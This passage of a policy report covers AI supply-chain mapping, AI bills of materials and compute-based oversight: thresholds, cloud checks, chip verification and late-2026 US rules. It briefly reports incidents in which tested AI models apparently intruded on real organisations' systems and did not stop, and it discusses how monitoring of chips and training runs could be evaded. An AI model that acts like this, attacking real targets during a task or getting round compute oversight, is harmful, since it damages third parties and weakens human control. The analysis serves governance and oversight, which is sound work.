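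These replies show that it is too strong to say model audits examine the "wrong object". But an employer still can't learn from an application test which component failed or who must repair it. In the example, the database could supply less history, the AI service could restore its old threshold, or the employer could have a person check each case before filing a report.

The employer might look for the cause by changing one component at a time. Removing work history would cut the unnecessary reports from 30 to six, and restoring the old threshold would cut them to five. Either change would seem to identify the cause, so the database's owner and the AI service could each blame the other. To decide who should make the repair, the employer would need to know what each had promised and whether either had warned against the combination. It may not even be able to run both tests, because an outside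 service doesn't have to let customers restore an old threshold.

Anthropic's incidents raise the same difficulty. Either a sealed network or a model that stopped when it met signs of a real target would have prevented them. Anthropic is working on both, with new requirements for its testing partners and more alignment training for its models. In July it said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It could investigate because it had the transcripts, could rerun the models and had Irregular's cooperation. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. Even if they had, they would have had none of this evidence to work out who needed to fix what.

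## Mapping the AI supply chain

When a product made from several companies' components causes harm, people need to know who supplied and controlled each part before they can decide who should repair it. Some researchers therefore want to map the AI supply chain, the network of organisations and components involved in building and running an AI system.

A map can record components, such as models, datasets and software, or it can record organisations and the deals between them. A hospital that hears of a flaw in a model needs a map of components to find out which of its products contain that model. A competition authority that wants to know how many developers rely on one cloud provider needs a map of organisations.

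### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how little of the supply chain a company can see, and call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but may be unable to trace the chain further. For example, some universities bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. A university would know who sold it the software, but might not know that Amazon was involved or who had labelled the training photographs. Amazon might not know which universities used the software, or how often it failed to recognise a student.

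The accountability horizon makes risks difficult to assess, although many AI laws depend on risk assessment. Assessing a product properly requires knowing both how the developer built the model and how people will use it. Developers typically know little about their customers' uses, and customers know little about training and testing. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough to assess the risks reliably.

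They also argue that documents such as model cards are of limited help, because a card describes one point in the chain and an investigator needs to know how the points connect. They suggest tracking data as it passes between companies, and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must. They acknowledge that these customer checks reveal only a step or two of the chain.

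A map could show an organisation more of its supply chain by combining what many companies know. If the maker of a university's exam software records that it uses Amazon, and Amazon records which firm labels its photographs, the university can follow the two records to a firm it has never dealt with.

Some supply chains change from one use to the next, which makes them hard to map. A camera system may contact a facial recognition service only when it detects a face, and a third company's alarm system only when the service recognises the person. Business relationships tend to last longer than these flows of data, so a map of organisations can stay useful even when the data's path varies.

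### Maps of models and datasets

Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues introduced Ecosystem Graphs, an early map of components, in 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as connecting foundation models with datasets, tasks and organisations to show the dependencies between them. If a dataset turns out to contain illegal images, for example, a reader can use such a graph to find the models trained on it and the products that use those models.

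People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can name the "base model" they started from. Researchers can follow these declarations from child to parent to reconstruct a family tree. In 2025 Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed the connections among two million models on the site. *ES-Trace* notes that researchers have used declared relationships to study how licences pass from one model to the next. A tree could show, for instance, that a model with a permissive licence descends from one whose licence forbids commercial use.

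A family tree of models based on declarations leaves out any link that was not declared. For example, a model trained on another model's answers may have no declared parent. Information about data is also incomplete. *ES-Trace* cites an earlier investigation of more than 1,800 text datasets, which found that hosting platforms omitted the licence in over 70% of cases.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of software components that security teams already use. When someone discovers a flaw in software, a company with up-to-date bills can search them to quickly find which of its products are affected.

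In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials. The guidance groups the fields into seven clusters, which cover the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The table uses some of these fields in an invented, much shortened bill for the employer's mental health chatbot.

| Cluster | Field | Entry |
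|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Timestamp | 2 November 2026 |
| System | Components | Message database, crisis analysis service, language model |
| System | Data flow | Database → crisis analysis service → employer's server → language model → employee |
| Models | Name and version of the language model | ReplyModel 2.1 |
| Models | Description of the language model | Fine-tuned from BaseModel 2; weak on sarcasm |
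| Models | Hash value of the language model | 9f3c…e71a |
| Models | Version of the crisis analysis model | Unknown |
| Datasets | Provenance of the fine-tuning data | Withheld |
| Security | Controls | Filters on inputs and outputs |

The hash value is a digital fingerprint of the model file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so the employer can check that its model is the one listed. Whoever writes the bill can't calculate a fingerprint for the crisis analysis model, because another company runs that model on its own servers.

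The entries "unknown" and "withheld" follow *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with 17 partner agencies and published in July 2026. The document covers all kinds of software and adds no fields specific to AI. An SBOM's author should distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, so that an investigator knows whether to question the author or look further up the supply chain.

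Two formats for these bills are in wide use, the Linux Foundation's SPDX and CycloneDX. Companies often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for managing security flaws. SPDX gained fields for models and datasets in April 2024. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how a group with more than 90 contributors considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. The group gave up some completeness to make the format easier to adopt, and left more ambitious fields for later versions.

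AI bills of materials can share a common format and still be incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a free tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool also scores each bill for completeness, and the average was 54.31 out of 100.

Even that score makes the bills look more informative than they are. Before deductions for important missing fields, the average bill earned about 57 points, roughly 44 of them for basic identification, such as the model's name and version, and for information about the bill itself. It earned fewer than six of the 30 points available for what a model card should contain, such as limitations and evaluation results. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were substantive.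 Some of the missing information may have been on the model's page, where the tool failed to find it.

About 73% of the bills gave a licence, but only 39% listed any datasets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) explains that tampered training data can create weaknesses that analysing the software alone won't detect. CISA says that someone who doesn't find a flawed component on a bill should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. But 61% of these AI bills listed no datasets, so searching them for a tampered dataset would find nothing even if the developer had used it.

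Most tools that generate AI bills of materials rely on information from model cards, according to *ES-Trace*, so the bills have the same gaps as the cards. Writing the bill while the model is training is more reliable. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this, recording the datasets and training environment and adding a digital signature. The tool works only if the developer chooses to use it, and it can't reconstruct the history of an existing model.

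### A map of organisations

Cen and colleagues have built the largest public map of the organisations behind AI, which they update regularly. They built it as follows:

1. They started with 36 "seed" companies and research groups that provide models, including OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Alibaba and Mistral.
2. For each seed and each month since November 2022, they ran Google searches that combined its name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". Some searches covered the whole web and others covered TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance. Each seed could yield up to 60 results a month.
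3. A program downloaded the text of the pages it could open, which excluded many pages behind paywalls.
4. A language model read each document twice and listed the relationships it described. It recorded who was involved, the kind of relationship, its direction, whether it was established or only proposed, and the passage that supported it.
5. For their analysis, the researchers merged different names for the same organisation and removed individual people, competitors' rivalries and relationships that had ended. They dropped any actor that appeared in fewer than three records, and merged reports of the same relationship within a month.

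The result covers more than 13,000 documents up to October 2026. The filtered network has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. A link might record that Amazon invested in Anthropic, that IBM partners with OpenAI, or that a British regulator has placed Google under special rules.

Google has the most connections, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues measured concentration among the 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies. The Gini coefficient was 0.835, where 0 means all companies have the same number of ties and a value close to 1 means a single company has nearly all of them. The best-connected 10% of companies held 80% of the ties. Ties concerning chips and computing were the most concentrated (0.881), and ties concerning data were the least (0.764).

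Cen and colleagues used a method called SpringRank to estimate how far upstream each organisation is, because a count of links doesn't distinguish suppliers from customers. The method treats each link as a spring that pulls the supplier towards a position one step above its customer, then ranks organisations by the positions that put the least total strain on the springs. For supplies of goods and services, the chip manufacturer TSMC ranked furthest upstream among organisations with at least 50 links. Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom came next, all of which supply chips or computing. US government bodies, Uber and Salesforce were among those furthest downstream.

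The ranking is plausible, but its top six omits ASML, the Dutch company that should rank above TSMC because it makes the machines TSMC needs to print advanced chips. ASML may have had too few links to qualify, because the search started from model providers and ASML is several steps away from most of them.

### How to read the numbers

Cen and colleagues count links without weighting them by money, so a contract worth $10 billion counts the same as a small partnership. They expect weighting companies by revenue would show even greater concentration, but public reports often lack reliable amounts. In February 2026, for example, articles about Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI gave figures from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion.

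Relationships that stay in the news also add more links to the count, because the researchers merge duplicates only within a month. Microsoft and OpenAI appear with an investment link in all 48 months, a partnership link in 47 and a supply link in 39, so this pair accounts for at least 134 links. A supply contract that the press reported once counts as a single link, even if a developer couldn't operate without it.

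Starting from model providers creates a larger bias. If 3,636 companies each had exactly 100 partners, their ties would be equally distributed and the Gini coefficient would be zero. But if a researcher looked up the partners of only 36 companies and found 100 different ones for each, the map would show 36 companies with 100 ties and 3,600 with one tie each. Its Gini coefficient would be about 0.49.

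The real search was broader than this, because articles about a seed company often mention deals between other companies. A coefficient of 0.835 probably reflects some real concentration, but finding out how much would require searches from other starting points. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings are skewed towards large model providers and hope to add more seeds.

The researchers also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the top 10%'s share fell during 2023 but have trended upwards overall. The researchers also calculate how many equally connected companies would produce the same concentration. This number, which is 51 for the whole period, has risen too, which suggests that ties are instead spreading across more companies.

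To check the language model's accuracy, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. They fully verified 45, couldn't check four (for example because the page no longer existed), and found one error, where the model had labelled an established relationship as proposed. One error in 46 checkable cases is a good result, but with such a small sample the true error rate could still be around 10%. The check can't detect relationships missing from the map or false statements in the documents, and about 80% of the links rest on just one document each.

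### What a map can reveal

A map can show that apparently separate companies depend on the same supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Cen and colleagues' dataset links Scale AI to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta bought almost half of a firm that its rivals had used. Any one developer's model card would be unlikely to include this information. A map that included testing contracts could also have shown regulators that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all relied on Irregular for cybersecurity tests. It wouldn't have revealed the open internet connection, but it would have given regulators a reason to inspect Irregular's test environments before an incident.

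Maps may also help to locate chokepoints, companies whose failure would disrupt many others. Cen and colleagues used software to divide the network into communities of closely connected organisations, and counted each company's links to other communities. For chips and computing, Nvidia had 165 such links and the next company, AMD, had 48. This suggests that trouble at Nvidia would spread widely. But a company is a true chokepoint only if its customers would struggle to switch to another supplier. The number of links doesn't measure this, since a small firm with one customer may be harder to replace than a cloud provider with a thousand.

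Mapping can draw attention to harms that occur long before anyone uses a model. Cobbe and colleagues describe how AI companies often outsource the cleaning and labelling of data to low-paid workers with insecure jobs in poorer countries. Companies can lower costs and legal risks by moving this work to places with weaker labour or privacy laws. Cheap water and energy, and lax rules on planning and waste, can also influence where they build data centres. An audit of the finished model would reveal none of this, and developers seldom mention it in model cards. A map that recorded who did the work and where could connect a complaint about working conditions to the developers who benefited.

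Existing maps cover pay and pollution poorly. Cen and colleagues searched mostly for terms about business deals, so they were less likely to find reports on either subject. Their dataset includes xAI's agreement with Mississippi to remove temporary turbines, but only because of one article. Data-labelling firms may also use subcontractors that never announce partnerships.

Lawmakers could use a map to decide where a new duty would do the most good. In the chatbot example, a law could make every employer test for changes to the crisis threshold, or it could make the AI service warn all its customers before changing anything. A map could show whether the service has thousands of customers, in which case the warning would be far cheaper. Governments can also use a chokepoint to enforce rules on everyone who depends on it, as proposals to oversee chips and cloud providers would.

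### What a map leaves out

A public map can't include deals that companies keep secret. Cen and colleagues avoided commercial databases so that anyone could check their sources, but their map therefore misses some deals that subscribers could look up. Companies announce deals that impress investors and have less reason to publicise a dependence on a single supplier, so the gaps aren't random. Two companies may be linked even if the map shows no link between them.

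Maps also go out of date. When Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023, customers could use OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud. Cen and colleagues' dataset still contains an established link, from an older article, under which Microsoft has "exclusive access" to OpenAI's technology. A newer entry records that OpenAI also offers its models through Google Cloud. Both entries summarise their sources fairly, but a reader who found only the older one would be misled. Bills of materials have the same problem. CISA recommends a new bill for every version of a product, but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that suppliers and customers may struggle to keep up.

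Even a complete and current list of parts doesn't show how they will behave together in a cascade. The bill for the employer's chatbot would show the order in which data pass through its components, but nobody could use it to predict how many unnecessary reports the two changes would cause together. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cautions that a bill isn't enough by itself, and recommends connecting it to tools that look for known weaknesses. Percy and Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, want accountability to combine a greater focus on supply chains with closer monitoring of outcomes. In the chatbot's case, someone counting formal reports would have noticed the increase, and the bill would have helped them find out whom to ask about it.

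Knowing about a link doesn't oblige anyone to act. The employer may discover who runs the crisis analysis service and still have no right to the old threshold. Companies can create such rights by contract. *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, an opinion piece on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by Kostakis Bouzoukas, the founder of an AI governance platform, recommends that a company secure certain terms before launching a product on another firm's model. These include advance notice of changes, a way to reverse them quickly, access to logs and a plan for ending the relationship. With advance notice, the employer could have tested the new threshold together with the work history before any employee was affected.

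Small customers may not be able to get such terms. Cobbe and colleagues point out that major AI providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services. A company with the bargaining power of Apple, which agreed in January 2026 to base its own models on Google's, can probably negotiate, but a start-up that pays a few hundred dollars a month probably can't, even if it understands its supply chain well.

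### What compulsory disclosure would change

Both sides of this argument mostly concern maps based on voluntary or public information. A regulator with the power to demand contracts could fill many of the gaps. It could require large developers to list their main suppliers of data, computing and testing, update the list within a fixed time and pay a penalty for false entries. The map's coverage would then depend on the law rather than which deals reached the news. The regulator could keep sensitive entries confidential, since a full public list might expose trade secrets or show attackers which supplier to target.

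CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the G7's voluntary AI bill of materials with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which will bind companies once they take effect.

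Article 25 of the AI Act sets out responsibilities along what the Act calls the AI value chain. The Act imposes heavier duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and most of these duties fall on the system's provider. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, if a start-up turns another company's general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, the start-up has to meet the provider's duties.

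Cobbe and colleagues argued that a draft of the Act would make the downstream company answer for training and testing it couldn't inspect, while the company that did the work would have no obligations. They feared that companies would pretend to comply. The final text partly addresses this objection. The original provider must give the new one the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give, though most free and open-source components are exempt.

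These rules give a company legal support for questioning its direct suppliers, which a map alone doesn't. They let it see only a little further along the supply chain, because each agreement covers one link and nobody has to combine the agreements into a map. They also exclude systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, and they protect trade secrets. Under Article 53, companies that build on a foundation model can get some information from its provider whether or not their product is high-risk, but the provider needn't identify its own suppliers.

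A disclosure law also can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that people have a right under data protection law to know who received their personal data. If the company responsible for the data doesn't know, it can name categories of recipients instead, which is much less useful. A disclosure law for AI would face the same problem for the parts of the supply chain each company can't see, unless it also required companies to find out who their suppliers' suppliers were.

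Even a complete map wouldn't settle who has to pay for a harm. In the online legal journal Jotwell, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that some people have already argued for strict liability because it is hard to single out one responsible party. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it wasn't at fault. If the employer were strictly liable for its chatbot, an employee wouldn't need to trace the supply chain to get compensation. The employer would then have a financial reason to map the chain itself, so that it could recover the money from whichever supplier caused the fault.

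## Oversight through chips, data centres and cloud providers

A developer can keep a supplier's name off a map, but it can't train a leading model without thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to house them and a great deal of electricity. Infrastructure-level oversight applies rules to these computing resources, either directly or through the companies that supply them. It takes four main forms, from the least to the most intrusive:

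1. A compute threshold sets an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.
2. Reporting rules make developers tell the government about large training runs.
3. Customer checks make cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, find out who their large customers are.
4. Verification mechanisms in or beside the chips record where the chips are or what they are doing.

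A threshold requires only one number from the developer, whereas some verification mechanisms would put monitoring devices inside data centres.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips, however, are physical objects, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at once.

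The argument relies on four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the size probably used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect an unwanted user. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated. TSMC, which relies on ASML's machines, makes most advanced chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the ones used in data centres.

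Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, to steer computing power towards beneficial projects, and to enforce rules by withholding it. Withholding computing power would give regulators a way to act on a bad audit result, which most current audits lack.

Governments usually regulate how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons this isn't enough for the most capable models. People can run a copy of a model on far less hardware than it took to train, so regulators can't find every copy. A model can also do great harm from a small deployment, for example by designing a pathogen that someone then shares widely. It may even do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The Hugging Face breach supports this point, since it began in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

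### How a compute threshold works

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, counted in single arithmetic operations. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust itself. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

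This model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but not California's threshold of 10^26. The table compares it with two other invented models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 40 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

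Large training runs are hard to hide because they use many chips for a long time. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 of these chips about 104 days.

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

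In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely. They call it misguided to debate whether thresholds should measure computation or capability, because regulators can use both. Developers know roughly how much computation a model will need before training begins, but testers can measure its abilities only once it exists.

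### Reporting training runs and checking customers

Training-computation thresholds work only if regulators get accurate figures. Few developers publish how much computation they use, and a regulator that relied on a developer's own report would have to trust the developer, as the reader of a model card does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud providers as a check.

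Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. At the speed assumed above, the run should take about six million chip-hours. If the cloud provider billed the developer for 25 million chip-hours of training, the regulator would have good reason to ask about the difference.

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to protect models from theft, keep records of how much computing power large customers use, verify customers' identities and some of their claims, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board.

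Cloud providers already collect billing data that includes much of the information needed for oversight. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use it to distinguish a large training run from the everyday running of a model and to estimate how much computation each used. Providers can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A customer might also disguise one kind of work as another, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

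The largest cloud companies often develop AI themselves or partner closely with developers. Google, for example, would have to keep records on its own training runs. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use, but records that a company keeps about itself aren't an independent check. Many countries would also have to adopt the scheme, because developers could otherwise move their work to a country with looser rules.

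### Verifying what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments that sign an agreement on AI could check whether the others are keeping to it, even if one of them is determined to cheat. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work, either in known data centres or with hidden chips.

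Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of their activity for confidential analysis | A supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
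| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, while secure computers repeat parts of the declared work | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie without being caught |
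| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips at full power for 125 days, or 30 million chip-hours, and its operator declares one training run that should take 25 million. Power meters would reveal the extra five million chip-hours, which are enough for about 7 × 10^24 operations. The operator might have used them to secretly train a second model, though one below the EU's threshold.

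Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, and say each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. This seems too optimistic about the layers that rely on people. A government that staffed a secret project with a few loyal employees would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The technical layers are less mature. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round them until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet.

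Support for this approach also comes from a fairly small group. Lennart Heim is an author of all four works that argue for thresholds, cloud oversight and verification, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected teams would be.

### Whether danger still depends on scale

Infrastructure oversight works best if dangerous models need far more computation than harmless ones. The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputed this link between computation and danger in a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that thresholds written into law are likely to fail.

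One reason is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, a developer could match the 3.6 × 10^25 model with 1.8 × 10^25 operations after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two, which is below the EU's threshold.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can have the same effect more quickly. Even if the stronger model crossed the threshold, a developer can use its outputs to train a similarly capable model with much less computation. Fine-tuning needs even less, typically under 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

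A model can also perform better if it uses more computation when it runs, for example by reasoning for longer or trying many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The extra computation is tiny compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. Spending 10,000 times as much on one hard question would still use less than a millionth of the computation used in training.

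*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces results that kept improving as the computation spent on reasoning at run time rose 10,000-fold, but suggests that a model at the level of GPT-4 is unlikely to make good use of a 100,000-fold increase. A regulator could count run-time computation towards the threshold, but the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The paper suggests adding a second, lower threshold for some systems, though this would cover more models that pose little risk.

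*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed the existing threshold of 10^25 operations and 81 will exceed the one at 10^26, with the numbers rising faster each year. This growth is a reason to raise the thresholds, so that regulators aren't overwhelmed, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower them, and no fixed threshold can address both concerns for long.

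Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for how efficiently a developer's algorithms use computation. It would handle efficiency gains better than a raw count of computation. But a regulator would have to judge how good those algorithms are, and developers guard them closely. The measure would therefore lose much of the simplicity that makes computation attractive to regulate.

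Hooker's objection is strong against using a threshold of training computation to decide which models are safe. Sastry and colleagues themselves accept that a specialised model trained with little computation could be dangerous, for example in military use. The objection is weaker against using a threshold to decide which models to examine first, because the largest training runs remain a likely source of new abilities. Early examination gives governments time to prepare before models trained with less computation gain the same abilities, but it doesn't stop those later models from spreading the abilities to many more people.

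### Hidden chips and released weights

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers at the start of 2026. Even if the estimate is much too high, smuggling shows that concentrated manufacturing and strict export controls don't ensure that governments can track or control where chips end up.

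A developer could also scatter its chips among many small sites. Developers normally keep them together because communication over long distances slows training. If they learn to train efficiently over slower connections, large power supplies and huge buildings will become less reliable signs of a large project. Monitoring devices in known data centres would not detect chips elsewhere, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites and scattered chips as a separate task. That search would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and people willing to report what they know.

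Infrastructure oversight is least effective once a developer has released a model's weights. People can then run the model on hardware too modest to attract attention, and retrain it with relatively little computation. Retraining with one per cent of the computation used for the 3.6 × 10^25-operation model would take 3.6 × 10^23 operations, which 100 chips could perform in about 104 days. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on computing power will be less effective for small deployments, especially when the weights are available. Governments that want to use infrastructure to control a dangerous open-weight model therefore need to act before its release.

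### American rules in late 2026

The United States once planned to use computing infrastructure to monitor AI safety. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of certain safety tests. It also called for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

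A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A second bill would add incident reports and outside audits. It was among 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Developers still have reporting duties under state laws such as SB 53.

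Customer checks have advanced further, though for a different purpose. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they aren't allowed to buy. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send such chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

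The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies when access exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At the training speed assumed earlier, these would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit would seriously hinder a company trying to train a frontier model but leave plenty of capacity for fine-tuning and running existing models.

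The rule also addresses one way of scattering chips by adding together data centres that share work over a network. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each would exceed the limit, even though neither does alone. A data centre that was already serving covered customers above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

The rule leaves a large gap because it controls only exports and transfers abroad. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that Chinese companies can use Nvidia hardware in data centres in the United States, and that the Commerce Department has allowed this under both Biden and Trump. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the department. But reporting would be voluntary, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), so a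 provider could choose not to report a valuable customer.

Congress is also close to requiring checks on chips' locations. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced chips with ways to detect smuggling. These could include inspections, company statements or signals that the chip answers. The time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If it answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer reveals much less, since the network may just be busy.

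In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already offers a tool for monitoring chips in different data centres, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

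Design choices may matter more than feasibility. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March allowed "periodic" inspections. Smugglers who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so inspections need to happen at random or at short notice. That version also gave the government up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training and wrote before the final text appeared, but nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason.

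On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes language from the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December, but Congress passes one almost every year. Location checks could help against smuggling, but they wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because those chips would be in their approved location.

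### Privacy, trade secrets and power

Monitoring computing power can expose sensitive information. A cloud provider's records might reveal when a developer is training its next model and how large the model will be. Google has objected to publishing such figures, arguing that they would help competitors. Confidential reports to a regulator would partly address this objection, but a regulator that collected them from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

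Schemes that cover only the largest users pose less risk to ordinary people's privacy. Heim and colleagues propose monitoring customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more, using information that providers mostly hold already. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing. But if efficiency gains allow smaller projects to produce dangerous models, governments will be under pressure to monitor many more people.

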